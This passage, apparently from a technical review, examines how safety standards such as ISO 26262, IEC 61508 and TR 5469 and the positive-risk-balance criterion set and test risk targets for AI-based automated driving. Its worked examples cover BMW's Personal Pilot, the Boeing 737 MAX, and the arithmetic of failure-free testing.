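TR 5469 also sorts AI by use. Level A is for AI inside a safety function, and it distinguishes AI that can make the function's decisions from AI that only supports the function, for instance by diagnosing faults. Level B is for AI that developers use only to build the function. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that designers have separated well enough to have no effect on it. The networks in BMW's three safety channels would be at level A. The planner of the factory truck would be at C or D, depending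 on whether its behaviour can influence the braking check. TR 5469 explicitly covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, and Fraunhofer IKS presents its design for Hitachi as an implementation of that guidance.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) doubts that TR 5469's description of AI is general enough. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses it, for example to make a prediction, and it treats the algorithm much like ordinary software. Ladkin's counterexample is the NF-15B, an experimental NASA fighter aircraft in which a neural network modified the flight-control commands. The output in this case is a command to the control surfaces, and he concludes that the report's considerations don't apply as they stand to such systems. His objection matters for learned planners, which also produce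 commands.

A technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow the report and turn its guidance into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the specification's first part on the website of the German standards body DIN, lists AI within a safety function, conventional functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a development tool. The specification was still in draft in late 2026. According to ISO/IEC, comments on the committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

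The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The IEC closed the vote on the general, software and definitions parts on 13 November but had not published them by early December (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). It will replace the 2010 edition, and its definitions include three software technology classes related to AI.

*BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, BSI's draft of the general part, would apply the standard to class I software, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements in TS 22440. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is finished, developers of class II components will have to wait for it or work from a draft. For class III, the draft allows a SIL for the hardware that runs the software but does not list the software as covered. A designer using a class III network would have to get the required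 integrity from the parts around it.

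## The view that the target should be set for the whole vehicle against human driving

Werling and colleagues worked out the limit on BMW's traffic-jam system, one failure in two million encounters with a partly blocked lane, from how often human drivers injure and kill people rather than from an integrity level. Engineers who take this approach think automated driving shouldn't be judged by a level for each component. They count the harm the whole car does, whether a bug, a worn part or a network's mistake causes it, and they accept the car if it does less harm on average than human drivers would in the same conditions. This criterion, which they call positive risk balance, goes back to a German government ethics commission that reported on automated driving in 2017.

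Werling and colleagues find ISO 26262 insufficient by itself because it deals only with departures from a car's specification. If the specification omits potholes, a car that hits one at full speed has not malfunctioned, and no safety requirement follows. Developers are also expected under the standard to fix every error they find. But if a car must detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each to within a metre, intensive testing will always turn up failures, however much developers improve the detector. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers sensors and software that work as designed but not well enough. For cars that drive without supervision, it suggests breaking a target for the vehicle down into targets for components, though Werling and colleagues consider it vague about how to do this.

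They write positive risk balance as an inequality:

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the number of injuries per hour of driving, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The system has to satisfy the inequality separately for all injuries, for severe and fatal ones, and for deaths alone, so fewer bruises can't make up for more deaths. Only crashes that the automated car brings about itself count against it. In their example, human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths in a billion hours. With an invented safety factor of 2, the limits are:

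| Injury | Human drivers, per hour | Limit for the system, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Slight or worse | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Severe or worse | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Fatal | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A company also has to convince others that its car meets such limits. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. The argument starts with a broad claim about the car and divides it into narrower claims until tests or analyses can support each one.

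Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) count UL 4600 among the standards that set high-level objectives but let developers choose how to meet them. In their templates for safety cases, they have developers record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. If a claim about detecting cyclists rests on summer trials, the lack of winter trials is a defeater, and the developers have to run winter trials or narrow the claim.

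UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable accident rate. Positive risk balance can serve as the top claim, but so can other criteria, such as reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) sums up this approach by calling "safe enough" an argument and not just a number.

A safety case for the whole vehicle suits cars in which one network turns camera images directly into driving commands, because such a car has no separate detector or planner to rate. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, think it is difficult to justify these systems by standards alone. They also report that safety cases have a weakness, because developers sometimes write them to document decisions they have already made. Setting a numerical limit at the start makes this harder.

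### From accident statistics to a budget for each scenario

The Personal Pilot is BMW's first Level 3 system, meaning that the driver may look away but must take over when asked. Its safety framework gives each hazardous scenario a share of the total limit. For a short event, such as another car cutting in, the engineers calculate:

injuries per hour = scenarios per hour × chance of a wrong reaction × chance of a collision × chance of injury

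For a lasting situation, such as following a truck, they replace the first two factors with the share of driving time spent in it and the hourly rate of wrong reactions.

Some scenarios need no protection. Werling and colleagues consider a tree that falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. They start from one reported tree fall on German motorways in ten years and cautiously assume one every five years. From this, they estimate that a given car meets the scenario 6 × 10⁻⁹ times an hour. Even if the car never reacts and always crashes, a 10% chance of severe injury gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries an hour. This is 0.4% of the rate for human drivers, so they accept the risk.

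In other scenarios, the company changes the product. If automatic lane changes would need a failure rate that the planned sensors can't realistically achieve, Werling and colleagues advise leaving the feature out. Restricting a system in this way can also tighten its target, because human drivers may have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain.

In the partly blocked lane scenario, the vehicle ahead steers around one that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car has to react in time. The scenario needs protection because a car that never reacted would kill someone every 500 hours on average, assuming 0.02 encounters an hour, a certain collision and one crash in ten fatal. The scenario's budget is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate in the table. This limits wrong reactions to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter for the whole chain from sensors to brakes, including the vote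 among the three sensor channels.

To check a design, they simulate many encounters with errors drawn from measured data. In their example, the first 100,000 simulated encounters gave a 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ chance of severe or fatal injury per encounter. At 0.02 encounters an hour, that is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. Speed was the main cause, because at higher speeds the sensors detected the obstacle later and the car took longer to stop.

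Fleet data showed that vehicles blocked the lane because traffic in the next lane was congested, so the engineers limited how much faster the car may go than the traffic beside it. A lower top speed would have made the system unavailable too often, and having the sensor channels react without first confirming a detection would have caused false braking. Because the target applied to the whole vehicle rather than to each detector, the engineers could meet it by having the car pass queues more slowly as well as by improving the detectors.

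Because Werling and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, the example can't show how safe the Personal Pilot is.

### The same hazard at ASIL B

Under ISO 26262, the blocked lane is rated E2 for exposure, C3 for controllability and S3 for severity. These add up to 8, which gives ASIL B, the second-lowest automotive level. A failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter, at 0.02 encounters an hour, allows only 10⁻⁸ failures an hour. That equals the hardware limit for ASIL D and is ten times stricter than the limit recommended for ASIL B. The comparison is loose, because the hardware limits count faults at any time and the 10⁻⁸ counts only failures during an encounter. Still, a developer could not work out from the ASIL B rating alone how rarely the car is allowed to miss the stopped vehicle.

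Werling and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to the tolerable risk implicit in ISO 26262's ASIL table. They reconstruct its order of magnitude and find it close to a criterion based on the lowest natural death rate of any age group. The criterion is a twentieth of that rate, which is 10⁻⁵ a year, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour for a car used 400 hours a year. This figure is the same on every road, while human performance varies. In the example, human drivers kill people at a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour, so the figure is looser than human driving. On a road where they killed someone every ten million hours, it would be four times stricter.

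The ASIL also depends on how much people use the car. Someone who drives 400 hours a year encounters eight blocked lanes, which fits E2. A taxi that drives 2,000 hours encounters 40, which is more than one a month, so the exposure rises to E3 and the hazard becomes ASIL C. Positive risk balance compares the car with a human driver per hour of driving, so the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per encounter is the same for the private car and the taxi.

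ISO 26262 rates each hazard separately, regardless of how many there are. Thirty hazards that each cause 10⁻⁹ deaths an hour together cause 3 × 10⁻⁸, three times the human rate. A car with these hazards fails under positive risk balance, even though no single hazard looks excessive. A whole-vehicle target also lets the company give a difficult scenario a larger share of the total allowed risk by reducing the share for an easier one.

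Separate ratings for exposure, controllability and severity can also miss correlations between them. Suppose half of the encounters happen at low speed, where the probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ and a crash has a 1% chance of causing death. The other half happen at high speed, where the figures are 9 × 10⁻⁷ and 19%. Multiplying the averages, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10%, gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per encounter. The correct figure is 8.6 × 10⁻⁸, because most failures happen at high speed, when crashes are deadliest. A simulation accounts for this correlation.

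Werling and colleagues propose that a revised or new standard link each ASIL to a range of failure rates and probabilities, as IEC 61508 does for SILs, and let developers set the tolerable risk separately. If the link kept today's hardware limits, the blocked lane would probably rise to ASIL D, and developers would need stricter methods in all three channels. They therefore also want the standard to permit lower levels for redundant channels that sometimes miss detections, once a numerical analysis has shown how software faults and these misses interact.

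For now, the framework keeps integrity levels for ordinary code, because there is no widely accepted way to measure software's failure rate. The comparison with human drivers covers errors the sensors and networks make when nothing has malfunctioned.

### Who bears the remaining risk

An average can improve while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers kill ten people in a billion hours, eight in cars and two on foot or bicycles, and an automated system kills two in cars and five on foot or bicycles. Total deaths fall from ten to seven, but pedestrians and cyclists die two and a half times as often. This matters less in a motorway traffic jam than in a city, where many more people are on foot.

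*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore argues that the risk target should account for whether vulnerable road users face more risk. One way is to apply the inequality to each group separately, and *Risk Management Core* (2023) allows for several acceptance criteria at once. This answers the objection in principle but requires more evidence. At a rate of two deaths per billion hours instead of ten, a company needs about five times as much driving to observe the same number of deaths.

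### Which human driver

The human rate includes deaths caused by drunk, tired and distracted drivers. If impaired drivers cause 30% of deaths in 2% of driving hours (invented figures), the rate for everyone else is about 7 × 10⁻⁹ an hour instead of 10⁻⁸. A system could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than an unimpaired one. A safety factor of 2 would cover this difference, but the choice of factor is a policy decision, as was the choice of tolerable risk for the chemical plant.

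The public may demand a larger factor of improvement over human driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews earlier surveys in which most people rated themselves above-average drivers and wanted automated cars to be substantially safer than human drivers. Pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

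The United Nations has chosen a better-than-average driver as its benchmark. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June. The draft's general requirement was performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this wording does not define a baseline or how a company would demonstrate equivalence. It prefers measurable criteria for particular scenarios.

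Proposed UN guidance leaves much of that choice to manufacturers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply it, and could compare the car with a reference driver, judge its behaviour, or both. A company could therefore still argue from accident statistics, but would have to justify its choice of drivers. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

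One of the new rules, a regulation for approving vehicles, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests.

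A footnote in the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion and lets manufacturers use other measures. The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026. The footnote's figure is ten times the human rate in the BMW example, but that example is illustrative, and the EU figure draws on accidents with buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A single figure for all of these could be too lenient for a slow motorway queue. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the EU rules tie the criterion to the conditions a system is designed for, while UN Regulation 157, the earlier rule for automated lane keeping, does not.

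### Scenarios missing from the list

The total risk is correct only if the engineers have found every scenario that contributes much to it. Werling and colleagues know of no method that can guarantee this. They keep the list of scenarios manageable by describing only conditions that affect the consequences of a wrong reaction. For example, rain makes late braking more likely but doesn't change what happens once the car has braked too late, so they account for it only later, when they estimate how often the system fails.

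They also rely on monitoring after the car goes on sale. A team could examine every emergency manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock and switch the system off on a stretch of road where incidents cluster. This works less well the rarer the missing scenario is. Suppose 10,000 cars each use the system for 100 hours a year, a million hours in all, and the missing scenario always causes a crash, with one crash in ten fatal. If the scenario occurs once in 5,000 hours, the fleet has 200 such crashes a year, and the team would notice within days. If it occurs once in ten million hours, the fleet would meet it only about once in ten years, but it would still add 10⁻⁸ deaths an hour, as many as human drivers cause in the example.

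## Rating a hazard when no driver is ready to intervene

A company that compares its whole car with human drivers still has to give each hazard an ASIL under ISO 26262. When the car drives itself, severity stays much the same, because a crash at a given speed does as much damage whoever was driving. Controllability and exposure change, because the usual ratings assume a driver who watches the road and chooses how to drive.

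Drivers can prevent a large share of the crashes that a detector's misses would otherwise cause. Suppose each of 100,000 cars comes up on a stopped vehicle eight times a year, and the detector misses one in 1,000. The fleet then has 800 misses a year. If 99% of drivers brake in time, the minimum for C1, about eight misses end in a crash. If 90% brake in time, the minimum for C2, about 80 do. If nobody is watching the road, all 800 misses of the same detector end in a crash.

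### Driver assistance and the steering limiter

The steering limiter in BMW's lane-keeping example works because a driver is there to intervene. It prevents violent swerves and leaves only gentle drifting, which Werling and colleagues rate C1 and expect to be classified as QM.

A C1 rating alone doesn't lead to QM. If drifting out of the lane could kill someone (S3) and the car is in situations where a drift would be dangerous on almost every drive (E4), the ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. To reach QM, a team has to argue that the crash would be less severe, that the dangerous situation is rarer, or that drivers can control a drift in general (C0).

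### Hazards behind a QM rating

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026) argue that networks rated QM can still cause hazards. Their example is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. Perception software checks that the car is on a suitable road, but it mistakes a smaller road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature. The driver accepts, and the car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

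They rate this event S2, E2 and C2. The sum is 6, so it gets QM, which means it needs no ASIL. They explain that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. Developers must still assess the remaining risk under ISO 21448, the standard for systems that work as designed but not well enough. It requires this assessment whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation.

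Abbaspour and colleagues use this assessment to derive requirements for the network, including at most one wrong road classification in ten hours. They also give 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre as a possible target for the car. At 100 km/h, the car travels 1,000 km in ten hours, so no more than one wrong classification in 1,000 may lead to an undesired event. The driver or some other safeguard has to catch the rest.

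The case study shows that a QM rating can depend heavily on the driver. C2 means that at least 90% of drivers would recover, in this case with their hands off the wheel and on a road the feature was not designed for. If fewer would, the hazard becomes C3 and needs ASIL A. The case study doesn't show how dangerous such features are, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion.

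### How quickly distracted drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers who were holding a device or looking at something other than the road took longer. Age had no consistent effect.

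The studies with slower averages also had more variation between drivers, which matters for controllability because the rating depends on the slowest drivers. Suppose, with invented figures, that attentive drivers need 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and have 6 seconds before a crash. If the times follow a bell curve, 2.3% of drivers are too late, which fits C2. If a visual task raises the average to 4 seconds and the spread stays the same, 9% are too late, which is still within C2. But if the spread grows in proportion, to 2 seconds, 16% are too late and the rating becomes C3.

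The experiments probably make drivers look better than they are. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020), who also worked on the meta-analysis, point out that participants knew they were in an experiment. They add that individual drivers could be much slower than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The meta-analysis also measured only how soon people took over, and a driver who takes over quickly may still steer badly.

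A learned component can fail without triggering a takeover request, because the car issues one only when it detects a problem. When a detector misses a stopped vehicle, for example, the car gives no warning, and the driver has to see the vehicle and realise that the car isn't braking. Takeover times measured after a loud alarm are a poor guide to how long the driver will take in that case.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

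Aviation has no controllability rating, but assumptions about pilots can have a similar effect by lowering a failure's severity class. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists faulty assumptions about pilot response times among the causes. The software involved, MCAS, had no learned component. It moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow.

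According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act immediately to counter it. It had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor reading that caused it.

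On the real flights, the bad reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a possible stall, and set off airspeed and altitude alerts. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on that aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they seem to have switched it back on. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

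ThePrint reports that Boeing expected pilots to recognise the failure within one second and react within three more, but the crew that landed safely took three minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS. Boeing had some warning that pilots could take longer than it expected, since CBS News reports that one of its own test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the outcome as "catastrophic".

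On the FAA's current scale, a major failure is allowed to occur 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The rule that no single fault may cause the failure also applies only if the failure is classed as catastrophic. One faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS repeatedly, so Boeing could not have kept that design if it had classed the failure as catastrophic. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume a prompt pilot response also consider every alert that could accompany the failure. Carmakers could similarly test drivers in the state they are likely to be in when the system fails, including bored or busy with a phone.

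### One hazard with and without a driver

The table applies the ISO 26262 scheme described earlier to a car that fails to brake for a stopped vehicle in its lane. The ratings are illustrative.

| Operation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, attentive driver | S3 | E2 | C1 | QM |
| Assisted, too many drivers distracted to justify C2 | S3 | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |
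| Level 3, driver looking away | S3 | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |
| Driverless taxi on motorways | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| Driverless taxi in a city | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |

A Level 3 driver is still a fallback for some events. In BMW's example, the car prompts the driver to take over before a construction site or when the traffic jam clears, and stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond. The car can't give that notice before a missed detection, so the hazard is rated C3. This results in ASIL B, the same level as BMW's blocked-lane case. Assisted driving with distracted drivers also gets ASIL B, so moving from assistance to Level 3 changes the rating only if drivers supervising the assistance pay attention.

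Removing the driver completely leaves controllability at C3. The ASIL rises further because the taxi is on the road for longer and, in a city, encounters double-parked cars on almost every trip. The company could lower the ASIL to C by making the taxi drive slowly enough for the crash to count as S2.

Removing the driver doesn't change the rating of every hazard. Unwanted braking can be rated ASIL D with or without a driver in the front car, because the driver behind has to react. The ratings increase most for missed objects and bad decisions, where the car's own driver used to be the safeguard.

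The change from QM to ASIL B or higher is considerable for the detector's developers. Werling and colleagues explain that from Level 3 upwards, a simple limiter is no longer enough, and every component that helps detect a dangerous situation or react to it must meet strict requirements. *Risk Management Core* points out that ISO 26262 states neither the acceptable risk behind the levels nor how much each level should reduce risk, which makes it harder to determine how much safer the components must become.

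### Exposure that depends on the car's own decisions

For a car with a human driver, engineers can estimate exposure from statistics on how people drive. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020) argue that this method does not work for an automated car, because the car's earlier decisions determine which situations it gets into.

Their example is a fault that limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. In an ordinary car, this is a hazard, and the engineers ask how often a driver needs to brake harder. An automated car that detects the fault can slow down and keep a longer following distance. At 108 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 56 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. With the fault, it can stop in the same distance from 76 km/h. If its designers have also programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will rarely need more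 than 4 m/s².

An exposure rating includes an assumption about how well the car drives. Suppose the operator of a driverless taxi avoids streets with many double-parked cars, reduces exposure from E4 to E3 and claims ASIL C instead of D. The claim holds only while the route planner keeps the car off those streets, so the safety argument depends on the planner, even though the hazard analysis treated the lower exposure as a fact about the world. Warg and colleagues warn of circular reasoning in such cases. Exposure also varies by place and season. A car that has current information about snow on the road can adapt more precisely than engineers who chose one snow rating for the whole country.

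*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also argues that exposure can depend on the system's strategic decisions. It criticises an annex to ISO 21448 that derives a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour by multiplying probabilities for exposure, controllability and severity. The paper argues that the annex also uses conditional probabilities incorrectly.

### The Quantitative Risk Norm

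Warg and colleagues propose to drop the list of situations and start from the accidents themselves. A company first sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, from frightening a pedestrian to killing one. It then sorts all possible incidents into types and gives each type a frequency budget. For every class of consequence, the contributions must stay within the limit:

sum over all incident types of (frequency of the type × share with this consequence) < limit for this consequence

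In their example, one type is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. Of these collisions, 70% cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Another type is a collision at 10 to 70 km/h. The remaining figures in the table are invented: the company allows 10⁻⁶ slow collisions and 10⁻⁷ faster ones per hour, and 80% of the faster ones cause moderate or severe injuries and 20% are fatal.

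| Consequence | From slow collisions, per hour | From faster collisions, per hour | Total | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | – | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Moderate or severe injury | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Death | – | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each budget becomes a safety goal, such as keeping slow collisions with pedestrians and cyclists below 10⁻⁶ per hour. The company can raise one budget if it lowers another. For example, it could allow 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ slow collisions per hour, but would then have to cut the faster ones by more than half to stay within the limit for moderate and severe injuries.

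Controllability and exposure are no longer rated. No collision counts against the budget if another driver swerves and avoids the crash, or if the car avoids the street altogether. As with positive risk balance, the budget covers every cause of a collision, whereas ASILs don't add up causes. Warg and colleagues note that thousands of software elements can inherit the rating of an ASIL A goal, and the goal still counts as ASIL A even though any of those elements could violate it.

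Warg and colleagues claim completeness as the main advantage. Engineers can never be sure that they have listed every dangerous situation, but they can define incident types so that every conceivable collision belongs to exactly one. This improves the safety goals, but it doesn't help engineers find the unusual situation in which the car hits someone. Warg and colleagues accept that this work remains and move it to the design stage, where it will probably be as hard as before.

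Exposure matters again at that stage too. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) applies the norm to pedestrians and divides the average time between encounters by the required time between accidents, which gives the share of encounters that may end in an accident. If the norm allows one serious impact in ten million hours and a pedestrian steps into the road once in 1,000 hours on a highway, the car is allowed to hit at most one in 10,000 of them. In a city where this happens once in ten hours, the limit is one in a million. Engineers still need to know how often people step out, which depends partly on the car's speed and route.

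In a follow-up by Gyllenhammar and Fredriksson, the car does this assessment while driving. It takes into account its capability, the conditions outside, and how well it and other road users could still control an event such as a jaywalker entering the road. This avoids fixing one exposure value in advance, but the assessment then depends on the car's estimates being right.

Warg and colleagues expect some people to object to a document that states how many deaths per hour a company allows. They reply that today's standards already contain such a figure implicitly. They also warn that a company could hardly assign all of the permitted deaths to collisions with children just because those collisions were the hardest to prevent.

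### Replacing the driver's reaction with the car's fallback

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), several of them from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, would keep the ISO 26262 table and redefine controllability for cars without drivers. Under the current rules, only the reactions of the driver and other people on the road count. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, they propose two new ratings. Transferability, from T0 (best) to T3, measures how reliably the car can hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. Predictability, from P0 (best) to P3, measures how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do. They combine the two as follows:

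controllability = T + penalty, up to a maximum of 3

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A driverless truck that has a reliable backup (T1) and that other drivers can usually read (P1) would get a controllability rating of C1. If a sensor failure on this truck could kill someone (S3) and the situation occurs about once a month (E3), the hazard would be rated ASIL A, compared with ASIL C if controllability were C3.

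Such a large reduction could be misused, so Shinde and colleagues add two safeguards. A company that has used the backup to lower the controllability rating normally may not count it again as a safety measure that meets the resulting ASIL. The company must also compare the backup's designed rating with the rating it achieves on a particular road. A truck designed to pull onto the shoulder might be rated T1 in general but only T2 where the shoulder is blocked and it has to stop in its lane. Shinde and colleagues offer the combined rating as supplementary evidence, not as a replacement for the official ASIL procedure.

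The proposal works best for failures that the car can detect, such as a dead sensor. If a network fails to detect a stopped vehicle and nothing else on board detects it, the backup never takes over. Transferability for that hazard is T3, and controllability is C3 again. Designers can improve these ratings only by adding a second means of detecting the vehicle and showing that it doesn't miss the same vehicles as the network.

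### The next edition of ISO 26262

A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. Omnex (2026), a training company, expects the second draft in the last quarter of 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The testing company UL Solutions had expected the edition in 2027. Its Chinese-language article *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024) lists possible content for the edition, naming machine learning in the software part and designs that keep working after a failure. The company also expects the edition to be consistent with ISO/PAS 8800 and with ISO/TS 5083, a newer document on automated driving. The committee is rewriting part 3, which contains the hazard ratings, and DIN's *Road vehicles* gives the part's new title as "Product development at the item level".

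ISO published the first edition of the technical specification ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, in April 2025. HORIBA MIRA's *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* describes it as guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 features that covers safe design, verification and validation, and the period after the car goes on sale. Companies that launch driverless services before 2028 can use it alongside ISO 26262, but the controllability classes in the current edition of ISO 26262 still assume there is a driver.

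## How much failure-free testing a target demands

However a company sets its target, it must show that its system meets that target. The most direct evidence is a long period of operation without a dangerous failure. The required length is simple to calculate, and for the higher integrity levels it is thousands of years.

### From a target rate to test hours

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is:

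P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−rT)

A system whose failure rate is exactly the limit r has about a 5% chance of running for 3/r hours without failing, and a worse system has a smaller chance. A failure-free test of that length therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below r. For functions with rare demands, about 3/p failure-free demands give the same confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below p.

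If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to 4.7/r, the time T at which the chance of seeing at most one failure, e^(−rT) × (1 + rT), drops to 5%. With two failures, it rises to 6.3/r. The table uses the most lenient limit in each SIL band.

| Level | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | Years for one unit | Years for one unit with one failure | Failure-free demands, if demands are rare |
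|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 54 | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 540 | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 54,000 | 30,000 |

Test hours can be split across several units. Ten test trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need 600 years to demonstrate the driverless freight train's ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A fleet of 1,000 trains would need six years, but the railway would have to put the whole fleet into service before it had the evidence.

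The test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails at half the permitted rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3/r hours without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the rate has a 74% chance. If the plan allows one failure in 4.7/r hours, the chance for the system at a tenth of the rate rises to 92%. Engineers have to choose the plan in advance, because if they start a failure-free test and extend it only after a failure, a system at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

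IEC 61508 recommends failure-free testing most strongly at SIL 4, where it takes longest, but Daniels and Tudor point out that another part of the standard states that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Life-critical software

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the arithmetic for aircraft at NASA. They took a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures, and calculated how long testers would wait on average to see the first one:

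| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours (1.14 million years) |
| 10 | 10⁹ hours (114,000 years) |
| 100 | 10⁸ hours (11,400 years) |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ hours (114 years) |

Reaching 95% confidence with a failure-free test would take three times as long. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Reliability growth models predict a program's final reliability from the trend as developers find and repair faults. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In the first program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair, or about fourfold per repair on the fitted line. To meet the aircraft requirement, a program that handles ten inputs a second needs a chance of failure of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continues,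 that takes 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take testers 340,000 years on average. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last fault that must be repaired ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Testing can become practical for a system that seldom receives inputs in operation, if testers can feed it inputs much faster. Butler and Finelli kept the aircraft requirement and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second. The expected testing time before a failure is then 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second in operation, 32 years for one input an hour, and 16 days for one input a month. They warn that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that someone or something also has to check each answer. Flight controls need about ten inputs a second, so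 this approach does not shorten their testing.

Shutdown functions benefit most from testing with simulated demands. A tester who can simulate one demand a minute can complete the 30,000 demands required for SIL 4 in three weeks. This speed made statistical testing of the Sizewell B reactor's protection software feasible.

### What a good test record allows an engineer to predict

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a good record. For someone with no other knowledge of the system, the chance that it runs for a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is:

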